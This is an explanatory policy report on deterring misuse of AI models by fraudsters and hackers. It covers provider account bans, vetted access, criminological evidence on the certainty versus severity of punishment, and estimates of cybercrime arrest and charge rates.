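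Legislators have learned from some of these problems. California and Illinois count the computing used for later training as well as for the original run, and California officials must review the definitions every year. New York's financial regulator can write new rules without going back to the legislature, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. In Europe, Gardhouse and colleagues note, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for extensive measures against misuse. Courts are slow too, and judges also apply old law to new tools. DWT also warned in April 2026 that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws.

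### Disruption in place of punishment

Disruption means making a crime harder to carry on, whether or not anyone is punished for it. The simplest form is an account ban, which a provider can impose the day it notices an account producing scam messages.

Banning accounts does little to deter fraud, because losing a chatbot account is a minor penalty, but it can disrupt fraud in progress. Banned users can open new accounts, so the effect depends on how quickly the provider bans them and how much a new account costs. Suppose an account earns a scam group $100 a day and replacing it costs $300, including a new phone number, a payment card and lost time. If the provider takes 30 days to ban the account, the group earns $3,000, far more than the replacement cost. If the provider takes two days, the group earns $200 and loses $100 on every account. An identity check that raised the replacement cost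 to $1,500 would make the accounts unprofitable even if each ban took two weeks.

The calculation assumes that the group needs this provider. If a competitor's model or an open-weight model would do nearly as well, a ban hinders the group only slightly. Bans therefore work best against people who rely on abilities they cannot get elsewhere.

That is a reason to guard the strongest abilities most closely. A developer can give the public a model that refuses dangerous requests in hacking and biology, and give the full version only to vetted users, such as a hospital's security team or a vaccine laboratory. Traceability measures check identity so that investigators can find an offender later, but vetting controls who gets the full version in the first place. It can therefore work even against someone who does not fear arrest.

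Restrictions that stop offenders also stop some legitimate users, which Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They think restrictions are justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are not enough, and the restriction can be aimed narrowly. Suppose 10,000 researchers need an advanced virology model and 100 people would misuse it. A check that wrongly rejects 5 percent of the researchers and lets through one offender in 100 would deny access to 500 researchers and give it to one offender. That may well be worth it for a model that could help start an epidemic. The same check on a service that helps 100 million people write emails would shut out five million honest users.

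Curl and Rozenshtein are more doubtful about restricting abilities. The knowledge that helps someone build a biological weapon can also speed up a vaccine, restrictions give people a reason to find workarounds, and enforcing them tends to concentrate power. They recommend strengthening the targets where possible, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. They concede that this isn't an option for some dangers, such as nuclear weapons. Restrictions also do nothing once a comparable open-weight model is available, so for hacking tools they may mainly give defenders time to make repairs.

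The US government has adopted disruption as policy for online crime in general. President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), on 6 March. The order gave several departments 120 days to produce a plan that names the transnational criminal groups behind scam centres and proposes ways to dismantle them. A new unit is to coordinate the work, and the plan must explain how the government will use commercial security firms' intelligence to identify, track and disrupt offenders.

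Other parts of the order deal with offenders US courts cannot reach. The State Department is to press foreign governments to act against groups on their territory, and governments that tolerate them may face sanctions, visa restrictions, trade penalties or cuts in aid. The threat then falls on a government that is easy to find rather than a fraudster who is not. The order also asked the attorney general to recommend a programme for repaying victims from money seized from the groups. Such a programme could compensate people whose own scammers were never caught.

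The order calls for prosecution as well as disruption. It tells the attorney general to keep prioritizing online fraud cases and to pursue the most serious offences that prosecutors can prove. It does not mention AI, but an AI provider that has just banned a scam group has much the same kind of intelligence as the security firms whose help the government wants.

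## What studies show about certainty and severity

Criminologists have found that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Researchers have tested this mostly on street crime and drunk driving. The claim that legal threats against AI users fail and the claim that better tracing would make them work both depend on this finding. Both claims are in doubt if the finding is weaker than commonly believed, or if it does not hold where arrests are as rare as they are online.

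### Arrest, and what comes after it

Beccaria thought that a moderate but certain punishment would make a stronger impression than a harsh one. Nagin reviewed the modern evidence and reached a narrower conclusion, that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. He limits the claim to apprehension because nearly all the evidence on certainty concerns arrest. Researchers have not shown whether crime would fall if courts convicted or jailed a larger share of the people police arrest.

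A US Justice Department summary of his work, the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), goes further and reports no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. Researchers have done little work on this question, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that there is no effect.

Estimating how well traceability would deter AI misuse by multiplying the chances of arrest and conviction assumes that raising either one by the same proportion has the same effect on offenders. Nagin sees no reason why it should. More arrests would probably deter offenders, but the deterrent effect of stronger evidence at trial is unknown.

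### Five studies of imprisonment

Most early studies of prison cannot show how well it deters crime. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared American states to see whether those that punished more had less crime. But imprisonment also prevents crime by keeping offenders off the streets (incapacitation), which could produce that pattern even if the threat of prison deterred no one. Crime can also affect punishment, for example if a state with crowded prisons releases people early. Later researchers followed states over time, but they used the number of prisoners per head, which combines how many offenders go to prison with how long they stay.

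Nagin finds five studies convincing. In one, David Weisburd and two colleagues ran a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, some of whom faced an imminent threat of jail if they did not pay. The threat was a powerful incentive to pay even when the jail term would have been short, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells".

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people with two strikes to people with one strike who had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time already served. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among those with two strikes, who faced longer sentences if convicted again. Helland and Tabarrok still calculated that the extra years in prison probably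 cost far more than the crimes they prevented would have.

The other three studies found little or no deterrent effect. Under Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences than state law allowed. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adults with juveniles in Richmond, and Richmond with cities whose gun homicide rates had followed a similar path. They found no apparent effect.

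David Lee and Justin McCrary studied offenders in Florida as they turned 18 and moved from juvenile to adult courts. The expected time in detention after an arrest more than triples at that point, but offending fell by only about 2 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. Using a national survey, Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men notice the change. On reaching adulthood, they raised their estimate of the chance that they would go to jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points. She found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

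Nagin explains the pattern by comparing two possible curves relating crime to sentence length. Suppose a town would have 100 burglaries a month if burglars never went to prison, and has 60 with a five-year sentence. If the relationship is a straight line, each year prevents eight burglaries, and a ten-year sentence would cut the number to 20. If the curve flattens out, the first year may have prevented 30 of the 40, and going from five years to ten might prevent only one or two more. Nagin thinks the flattening curve fits the evidence better, because short jail terms got people to pay their fines while long additions to already long sentences had little effect.

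On this reading, severity matters mostly when a penalty is first introduced. Adding two years for the use of AI to a ten-year fraud sentence would deter little additional crime. Criminalizing the publication of sexual deepfakes in a place where it was legal could deter more, because there was no penalty before.

### Police numbers and patrols

The evidence that police deter crime is stronger, partly because police numbers sometimes change suddenly for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, presumably because fraudsters have less to fear from police patrols.

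In 2001, a police officer in Cincinnati killed an unarmed Black man. Riots and a federal investigation followed, officers made fewer arrests for minor offences, and crime rose substantially. In Washington, Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok used the terror alerts that followed the attacks of September 11 to study how police presence affects crime. The alert level rose four times between March 2002 and July 2003, and police presence around the National Mall reportedly grew by half each time. Crime there fell on high-alert days.

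Economists express the effect of police numbers on crime as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime when police numbers rise by 1 percent. Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, put earlier estimates between −0.1 and −2. They consider Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's estimates the most precise: −0.67 for murder, −0.56 for robbery and −0.23 for burglary. On those estimates, a city that hired 10 percent more officers could expect roughly 7 percent fewer murders but only 2 percent fewer burglaries. Chalfin and McCrary used data on American cities from 1960 to 2010 and found an elasticity of about −0.5 when they weighted each crime by the harm it does. They think many earlier estimates were inaccurate because cities' counts of police officers are unreliable.

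In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the literature, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to the availability of good legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

Where the police go also matters. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections accounted for half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly assigned extra patrols to some of these "hot spots," roughly doubling police presence, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Seven of the nine evaluations in a later review found significant reductions.

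Nagin distinguishes between police as apprehension agents, who catch people after a crime, and as sentinels, whose presence stops a crime from happening. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels. Researchers found no evidence that answering calls faster led to more arrests, since most people call well after the offender has left, and better detective work probably doesn't raise the risk of arrest much either. This makes the results hard to apply online, because investigating AI fraud is detective work. The AI provider may be more like a patrol, since it can refuse a request or ask for identification while the fraudster is still deciding what to do.

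A low enforcement rate does not prove that enforcement deters nobody, because arrests per reported crime leave out the crimes that people considered but thought too risky. For example, fraudsters might have 1,000 opportunities, of which 200 carry a 50 percent chance of arrest and 800 carry a 0.3 percent chance. If they take only the 800 safer ones, the recorded enforcement rate will be 0.3 percent, although the average risk across all 1,000 is about 10 percent.

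### Putting offenders in a DNA database

Hiring police changes many things at once, but a Danish reform in May 2005 came closer to changing traceability alone. It let police take DNA from almost anyone charged with an offence that could bring 18 months in prison. Within five months, the share of charged people whose DNA police registered rose from 4 percent to almost 40 percent. Anker and colleagues compared people charged shortly before and shortly after the reform.

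DNA registration cut the probability of a new offence within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent. Registration also makes police more likely to notice reoffending, which would hide part of any drop. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked at charges brought very soon after a crime. A DNA sample takes about four weeks to process, so the database could not have helped police bring these charges, and a fall in them had to mean that people were committing fewer crimes.

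Registration made police an estimated 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify the offender, and crime fell by an estimated 2.7 percent for each 1 percent increase in the probability of detection. The effect was larger for first-time offenders and statistically significant for every group except older offenders. Registered people were also more likely to find work or go back to school.

Of the measures criminologists have studied, a police DNA register is probably the closest to an identity check for AI accounts. It left penalties unchanged but made future crimes easier to trace to a person. However, the people in the register had already been charged with a crime and knew that the police had their DNA. It is also easier to get past an identity check with a stolen passport than to evade a DNA match.

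American results are more mixed. Doleac (2012) found that violent offenders with a DNA profile were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders without one, so the greater chance of getting caught seemed to outweigh any deterrence. At the state level, though, larger databases reduced crime, especially offences such as murder, rape and vehicle theft, where police often find forensic evidence. The probability of an arrest for a new crime fell as the databases grew, which Doleac thinks was probably because the mix of offenders changed. If the people who are easiest to identify give up crime, those who carry on will be harder to catch, so a measure that deters crime can lower the arrest rate.

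### The case for severity

Mendes and McDonald think researchers have underestimated how well prison sentences deter crime because they used the wrong equations. Many studies add up the effects of arrest risk, conviction risk and sentence length. In such an equation, an extra year in prison has the same effect whether police catch everybody or nobody. Mendes and McDonald would multiply the three factors instead.

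Mendes and McDonald collected 39 analyses from 33 published studies of how crime responds to the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction and the severity of punishment. The analyses that added these three elements almost never found that severity deterred crime, but 15 of the 24 that multiplied them did. Mendes and McDonald then reanalysed 1970 data from 31 or 32 American states, which another team had used to argue that sentence length made no difference. They found that longer expected time in prison was linked to lower rates of robbery, burglary and larceny.

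Their figures also allow a rough comparison with online fraud. The last row of the table is hypothetical. It uses the estimated enforcement rate for cybercrime and generously assumes that every arrest leads to a conviction and four years in prison.

| | Cleared by arrest | Convicted, if arrested | Time served | Expected time per offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery, 1970 | 34% | 19% | 34 months | 55 days |
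| Burglary, 1970 | 20% | 5% | 21 months | 6 days |
| Larceny, 1970 | 12% | 5% | 19 months | 3 days |
| Online fraud, hypothetical | 0.3% | 100% | 48 months | 4 days |

If offenders respond to expected time in prison, as Mendes and McDonald believe, the fraudster in the last row faces about the same threat as a thief did in 1970. If they respond mainly to the chance of arrest, as Nagin believes, a burglar in 1970 faced a threat more than 60 times greater than the fraudster does. Much of the argument over longer sentences for AI fraud depends on which of them is right. Even if Mendes and McDonald are, the sentences would have to be extreme. They tentatively suggest that the expected prison time for a property crime should be between half and three-quarters of a month. At an enforcement rate of 0.3 percent, that means 14 to 21 years for everyone arrested.

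*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* suggests that certainty may appear to deter more than severity because of how the rates are calculated. The crime rate is offences divided by population, and the arrest rate is arrests divided by offences. If police record more offences, the crime rate rises and the arrest rate falls, even if nobody's behaviour has changed. In the 1970 data, the arrest rate seemed to have nearly three times the effect of sentence length on robbery. Once the paper separates out the number of offences, arrests no longer have a significant effect on either robbery or burglary, while time served still does.

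That is a fair criticism of the older studies, but the correction is also flawed. It includes the number of offences as an explanation for the crime rate, which is calculated from the number of offences, so there is little left for arrests to explain. The criticism does not apply to the randomised patrols, the terror alerts or the Danish register, which do not depend on comparing arrest rates across states. The paper argues for a balance rather than for moving money from police to prisons, on the grounds that criminals have to be caught, convicted and then punished.

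The people in the study who paid their fines did so because jail was both likely and unpleasant, and Nagin notes that the researchers did not call their result a miracle of certainty. In his view, the consequence has to hurt but need not be draconian. Identifying offenders may therefore not be enough to deter AI misuse. If police named every person who made a sexual deepfake but prosecutors dropped every case, the fear of being named would probably wear off.

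Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, criticise both camps in the debate over certainty and severity for studying one dimension at a time. Every real punishment has some degree of certainty, severity and speed, and they argue that researchers should model how these interact. A harsher sentence may do almost nothing when certainty is low. They also think it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters at all, despite all the research.

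*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) presents a formal model in which a heavier penalty reduces violations only if the enforcer has committed to monitoring. If an agency doubled the penalty and then halved its monitoring, the offender's incentive to comply would not change. A legislature that raises sentences for AI fraud without funding investigators risks the same result.

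### Newer evidence that prison can deter

Several recent studies give more support to punishment as a deterrent than the reviews by Nagin and by Chalfin and McCrary do. *Crime and punishment in times of pandemics* notes that people mostly respond more to the probability of a sanction than to its size, but that economists using better methods have found that penalties do affect crime and reoffending.

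In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two men convicted of the same crime could therefore leave prison on the same day facing different added sentences if they reoffended, depending on when they had gone in. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found in 2009 that each extra month of remaining sentence reduced a former prisoner's chance of reoffending by about 1.3 percent. *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, Roodman's 2017 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that the prospect of prison deters very little overall.

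Swedish courts never imprison drunk drivers whose blood alcohol is below a fixed limit, and above it the average sentence rises steadily with the alcohol level. Jansson, Petterson-Lidbom and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Sentence Length and Recidivism* to estimate that a month in prison cut reoffending over the next five years by about 80 percent.

The most relevant new study concerns fraud and other financial crime in Finland, where courts must by law assign cases to judges at random. Some judges send more people to prison than others, so similar defendants get different sentences by chance. Kristiina Huttunen, Martti Kaila, David Macdonald and Emily Nix followed 44,611 defendants tried by 752 judges. *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (American Economic Association, 2026) reports that a prison sentence reduced the probability of a new charge within three years by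 43 percentage points, and the probability that the defendant's workplace colleagues would commit financial crimes by 27 points. The average sentence served was only 142 days, and the effect on defendants appeared two years after sentencing, so it did not come from locking them up.

These effects are so large that a second study should confirm them before anyone relies on their size. Almost half of Finland's financial defendants reoffend within five years, so a 43-point drop would mean prison prevented most of that reoffending. The estimate applies only to borderline cases, in which one judge would choose prison and another would not. Macdonald also warns that it may not hold in countries whose prisons do less to rehabilitate people.

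The Finnish and Swedish results conflict with Nagin's conclusion that prison leaves reoffending unchanged or makes it slightly worse. The kind of offender may explain the difference. Financial defendants in Finland tend to be older, better educated and more often employed than other nonviolent offenders, so they have more to lose. Somebody like David Sanchez, who lived under the same courts as his victims, might respond as the Finnish defendants did. A worker in a Cambodian scam compound probably has no employer or neighbours who would think less of him for an arrest. Sentencing can also only change the later behaviour of people the police have already found.

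The effect on colleagues is more relevant to general deterrence, because the colleagues had not been punished. They had seen someone they knew go to prison for something they might have done, which is a much stronger signal than a newspaper report about a stranger in another state.

### Do people know the real risk?

All of this assumes that when police catch more offenders, would-be offenders notice. *Arrested Development* (Pickett and Roche, 2016) argues that criminologists have taken this for granted. Several earlier studies had compared people's estimates of their risk of punishment with the actual risk, and none found a relationship. Pickett and Roche say Nagin and Apel dismissed those results on weak methodological grounds, and suggest that people may judge their risk by intuition and mental shortcuts. The studies of police numbers give some support to Apel's view that people respond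 to changes in enforcement, since crime probably would not have fallen on high-alert days if nobody had noticed the extra officers.

Drunk driving provides the clearest case of the perceived risk of arrest differing from the actual risk. During a three-year programme of special patrols in Stockton, California, the risk of arrest was nearly ten times higher than usual. *Using Computer Models to Predict Prevention Policy Outcomes* describes how alcohol-related crashes fell after the local news reported this, then rose again when the coverage died down, although the patrols continued. By the end of the programme, crashes were back at their old level.

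More accurate beliefs about the risk of arrest can also weaken deterrence. Mark Stafford pointed out in earlier work that people learn from avoiding punishment as well as from suffering it, and from other people's experiences as well as their own. Suppose a newcomer to fraud believes that about one fraud in ten leads to arrest, as firmly as if he had seen one arrest in ten frauds. If he then hears of 50 more frauds with no arrests, his estimate falls to one in 60. If the punishment would feel like losing $500,000, the expected cost of a fraud drops from $50,000 to about $8,300, and a $10,000 fraud starts to look worthwhile. Online forums where criminals swap stories could lower their estimates quickly.

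Overestimates of the risk of being caught therefore help the police, but they are easily corrected. Tyler observes that deterrence relies heavily on ordinary people exaggerating this risk. A teenager thinking about making a fake nude probably exaggerates it, or at least has no forum where others would correct him.

People's estimates of the risk of punishment, even when high, explain only part of their behavior. Tyler cites a study of drug laws in which perceived risk accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. He ranks certainty as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity, but thinks all three have weak effects compared with whether people regard the law and the authorities as legitimate. Still, *What Deters Crime?* describes a meta-analysis of 700 studies that, taken together, went against the idea that legal sanctions have no effect.

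Tyler also notes that deterrence works better for crimes people commit for money than for crimes of emotion. This complicates the usual account of which AI offenders the law can reach. Fraudsters are the most likely to weigh the risk of punishment but the hardest to identify, while a man who makes sexual images of a former partner in a rage is easy to identify but may not consider the risk at all.

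### When arrests are as rare as three in a thousand

American police clear about 59 percent of homicides and often fewer than 15 percent of property crimes, according to Arnold Ventures' *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a policy brief from January 2026. Nearly everything researchers know about certainty comes from crimes with clearance rates like these. The estimated rate for cybercrime is at least an order of magnitude below that range, so researchers cannot assume that the same relationships hold.

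Predictions from the Danish results depend heavily on whether offenders respond to proportional or absolute changes in the risk of being caught. Suppose police doubled the enforcement rate for online fraud from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. If fraudsters respond to proportional changes as strongly as the people in the Danish study did, fraud would fall by about 85 percent. If they respond to absolute changes, fraud might fall by 4 percent, because the 0.3-point increase is about a twelfth of the increase that registration produced in Denmark. The 85 percent figure is hard to believe, because a fraudster who learned that his chance of arrest had risen from three in a thousand to six in a thousand would probably feel as safe as before. The 4 percent figure is a more reasonable guess, and it suggests that modest gains in tracing would not soon reduce crime by much.

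Below some threshold, risk may not deter at all. Tyler cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster, who put the threshold at a likelihood of around 30 percent. Among serious young offenders, perceived risk made a difference only once it passed 30 to 40 percent, and its effect was larger near the top of the scale. The idea of a threshold goes back to Charles Tittle and Alan Rowe, who reported in 1974 that arrests in Florida's cities and counties reduced crime only where police cleared at least 30 percent of crimes. *Certainty of Arrest and Crime Rates for Major Felonies* (1976) also studied Florida, found serious flaws in their analysis, and concluded that the level of arrests needed varied by crime.

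A fixed threshold of 30 percent in the actual arrest rate is hard to reconcile with evidence that burglary falls when cities hire police, even though police solve few burglaries. A threshold in perceived risk is more plausible, since burglars may overrate their chance of arrest. But if professional fraudsters judge their chance accurately, even a tenfold increase, from 0.3 to 3 percent, would leave them far below 30 percent. Only those who consider their risk over a whole career could reach the threshold, since at 0.3 percent per fraud, the chance of at least one arrest reaches 30 percent after about 120 frauds.

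Tyler's response to thresholds is to concentrate enforcement. If police could make 1,000 arrests a year, spreading them over 333,000 online frauds would create a 0.3 percent risk of arrest. Concentrating them on a category with 3,000 cases, such as sexual deepfakes that victims report to their local police, would create a 33 percent risk, above the supposed threshold.

In the 1990s, Boston police tried to deter gang shootings through Operation Ceasefire. They called gang members to meetings and warned them that if anyone in the gang committed serious violence, the authorities would use every legal means against all of them, including prosecution for unrelated drug offences. Other cities copied the approach. In High Point, North Carolina, where police used it against drug markets, early reports described very large effects, but later estimates were more modest. The approach requires police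 to know whom to warn. They could warn the pupils of a school where deepfakes have circulated, but not the members of an anonymous fraud ring.

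## How often cybercriminals and AI misusers are identified

Police can only warn or arrest people they have identified. In the United States in 2016, they made about three arrests for every thousand reported online incidents. That figure predates today's AI tools and is based on patchy data.

### Where three in a thousand comes from

The US government does not publish an enforcement rate for cybercrime, so Eoyang, Peters and colleagues estimated one in *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper for the Washington think tank Third Way. For incidents, they used the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received in 2016. For arrests, they added the 581 that state and local police reported for hacking, the 251 that the Secret Service reported for cybercrime, and an estimate for the FBI's field offices. The FBI no longer published a separate figure, so they assumed between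 49 arrests, the 2015 number, and 105, the 2014 number.

These add up to between 881 and 937 arrests. The paper gives 871 to 927, apparently because of an addition error, but the arrest rate is 0.29 to 0.31 percent either way. Eoyang and colleagues then adjusted for unreported crimes. If only one victim in six goes to the authorities, the 0.31 percent rate falls to about 0.05 percent, or one arrest for every 2,000 crimes.

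That last step depends heavily on the reporting rate. Research by The Cyber Helpline, a British charity, found that 36 percent of cybercrime victims report to the police, compared with 79 percent of victims of offline crime (described in SecureWorld, 2024). Using 36 percent instead of one in six would raise the American rate to 0.11 percent.

A bigger problem is that the arrests and the complaints cover different crimes. Most of the arrests were for hacking, but people also complain to the IC3 about romance scams, stalking and goods that never arrive. Someone arrested for selling nonexistent puppies would probably be counted under fraud, and so be missing from the 581 arrests. In 2016, the IC3 received 33,029 complaints about personal data breaches, ransomware and malware, the categories closest to hacking. Dividing the same arrests by those complaints gives a rate just under 3 percent. That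 is probably too high, since some of the Secret Service's arrests are likely to have been for other kinds of online crime. But the count also misses some arrests, because only 6,849 of the country's roughly 18,000 state and local agencies supplied figures.

The enforcement rate is also hard to compare with the clearance rates reported for other crimes. It divides arrests by incidents, while a clearance rate measures the share of cases that police solve, and one arrest can solve hundreds of cases. In December 2025, Indian police working with the FBI arrested six people over a call centre in Noida that had defrauded more than 600 Americans, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Even if those six were the whole gang, the enforcement rate for its crimes would be about 1 percent, while the clearance rate would be 100 percent. In San Diego the month before, investigators arrested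 nineteen people over scams on more than 500 elderly victims, an enforcement rate of about 4 percent.

The gap between 0.3 percent and the 18 percent of property crimes that American police cleared in 2016 is partly due to how cases are counted. How much is unclear, because nobody publishes how many online complaints each arrest resolves.

### Risk per offence and risk per offender

Someone who commits many crimes runs the risk many times. If p is the chance of arrest for each offence, and the offences are independent, the chance of at least one arrest over n offences is

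1 − (1 − p)^n

If each offence carries a 0.3 percent chance of arrest, a scammer with 200 victims has a 45 percent chance of being arrested at least once. If the chance per offence is 0.05 percent, his overall chance is about 10 percent. A 45 percent chance is a serious risk, even though any single fraud seems to carry almost none.

However, the offences are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one offender in ten is careless and has a 3 percent chance of arrest per offence, while the other nine are careful enough that police never find them. The average risk per offence is still 0.3 percent. After 200 offences each, police will have arrested nearly all the careless offenders and none of the careful ones. That is about 10 percent of the total, compared with 45 percent if every offence carried an independent 0.3 percent risk.

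Other links between offences raise an offender's risk of being caught. Each new victim may give investigators another phone number or bank account, and the FBI combines related IC3 complaints into a single referral, partly so that prosecutors will consider the case large enough to take. An offender who reuses the same accounts may be much more likely to be caught after the 200th fraud than after the first.

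Even a high risk of arrest over a career may not deter offenders, because the arrest may come too late. If the risk is 0.3 percent per crime, an offender commits 333 crimes on average before being arrested. The average loss in the complaints the FBI received in 2025 was $20,699, so 333 crimes would bring in about $6.9 million, though he would usually have to share it. The arrest is a long way off when he decides whether to start, and each further fraud adds a risk of only three in a thousand.

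### More recent counts

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2016, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It describes arrests in particular operations, including about 175 in India that year, but gives no national total to compare with the complaints. If American arrests had stayed near 900, the enforcement rate would have dropped to about 0.09 percent. Keeping it at 0.31 percent would have taken about 3,100 arrests.

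Federal sentencing records give some reason to doubt that punishment kept up with reported internet crime. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) used a search of case files to identify 525 people sentenced in fiscal years 2014 to 2021 who had used hacking, defined broadly enough to include phishing and password guessing. The yearly number stayed between 55 and 81, with no trend, while complaints to the IC3 rose from 288,012 in 2015 to 791,790 in 2020. The commission's figures exclude hackers sentenced in state courts.

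The same records give some evidence of whom the courts can reach. The commission also looked at people who used cryptocurrency or the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Among those sentenced for fraud involving any of these technologies, 71 percent were US citizens. Yet the FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest fraud of 2025, largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia.

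England and Wales have better figures because the government publishes the outcomes of fraud reports. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* records 5,530 charges for fraud in the year to March 2025, against 1,225,778 recorded offences. For computer misuse, which covers hacking and malware, there were 61 charges against 55,576 offences. Some of the charges relate to offences from earlier years, so these figures give only approximate charge rates.

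The ONS, the UK's statistics office, also runs a survey that includes unreported crimes. Its estimates for the same year were 4.2 million frauds and about 692,000 incidents of computer misuse. The table compares the British figures with the different versions of the American one.

| | Arrests or charges | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016, all complaints | 881–937 arrests | 298,728 | 0.3% |
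| US 2016, data breach, ransomware and malware complaints | 881–937 arrests | 33,029 | just under 3% |
| England and Wales, recorded fraud | 5,530 charges | 1,225,778 | 0.45% |
| England and Wales, fraud including unreported | 5,530 charges | 4.2 million | 0.13% |
| England and Wales, recorded computer misuse | 61 charges | 55,576 | 0.11% |
| England and Wales, computer misuse including unreported | 61 charges | 692,000 | 0.01% |

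The British fraud rate is similar to the American one, but it counts charges rather than arrests. Charges are harder to secure, so the British result is somewhat better. The British rate is still about a fourteenth of the 6.3 percent for other crimes with victims in the same year.

The British data also show where cases stop. A national unit run by the City of London Police reads the reports and sends local forces only those with a workable lead, which was about 4 percent of frauds. Forces closed 12,552 fraud cases that year without finding a suspect. They closed another 18,484, more than three times the number they charged, in which they had a suspect but the evidence was too weak or the victim did not want to go on. Most frauds therefore fail on the early rungs of the attribution ladder, and most that reach a suspect fail on the next rung, proof. Better tracing would produce more suspects,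 but without more detectives and prosecutors, many of the new cases would probably end the same way.

The count of 61 charges for computer misuse may be too low. The Solicitor General said in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025), that 197 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing in the same year, and 992 over five years. One defendant can face several of these charges, and agencies other than the local police do not have to report their outcomes. Even 197 would be only 0.35 percent of recorded offences.

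The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud and computer misuse while the police move to a new reporting system, so there are no newer figures for those offences to compare. The charge rate for other crimes with victims rose to 7.3 percent that year.

American cybercrime figures may improve slowly. According to the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), at least 13 federal agencies collect information on cybercrime, but they have no common definition and no way to combine their results. Victims also have little incentive to report. The report recommends that police add a cybercrime marker to their ordinary records, so that an extortion case, for example, could also be counted as ransomware. None of the report's main categories would show whether the offender used AI.

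### How much reported crime involves AI

The FBI began publishing a separate figure for AI in its report on 2025. That year 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of all losses, and their average loss was nearly $40,000, about twice the overall average. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Scams using cloned voices of relatives in distress, one of the best-known types of AI scam, accounted for a little over $5 million.

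These are complaints in which the victim noticed or suspected AI, and the FBI points out that many victims do not. Someone who loses her savings to a fake investment adviser cannot know whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. The true number could be many times higher, though some victims may blame AI wrongly.

An enforcement rate of 0.3 percent would mean about 70 arrests for those 22,364 complaints. Nobody publishes the actual number of arrests. Prosecutors have little reason to record that a fraudster used a chatbot, and it usually does not affect the sentence.

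### What AI companies can see

AI companies hold evidence about misuse that the police do not have. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts too, but the analysis includes only those it knew enough about to study their methods. About two-thirds of the 832 had used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into.

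The 832 accounts may represent more or fewer than 832 offenders, because one person can open several accounts and a group can share one. Anthropic could also ban all the accounts without learning anyone's name, so the number measures how often a provider notices misuse and ties it to an account. It doesn't measure how much misuse the company missed.

Besides its logs, an AI provider has users' sign-up details, which sometimes match evidence from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose activity fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. One account's sign-up email address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

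Users also tell chatbots things unrelated to the attack. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), members of a covert influence operation asked ChatGPT to polish work reports describing how they tried to avoid exposure. Human accomplices might have kept such reports to themselves, but a provider that stores conversations has a copy of them.

An AI company sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models for different steps. A fraudster might write a script with one model, translate it with another and clone a voice with a third. The first company would see a sales pitch and the second a translation, but neither would see the phone call or the money. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no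 AI company would see what he did with it.

A provider may also find an account alarming without knowing what its user will do. OpenAI, for example, banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account months before the shooting.

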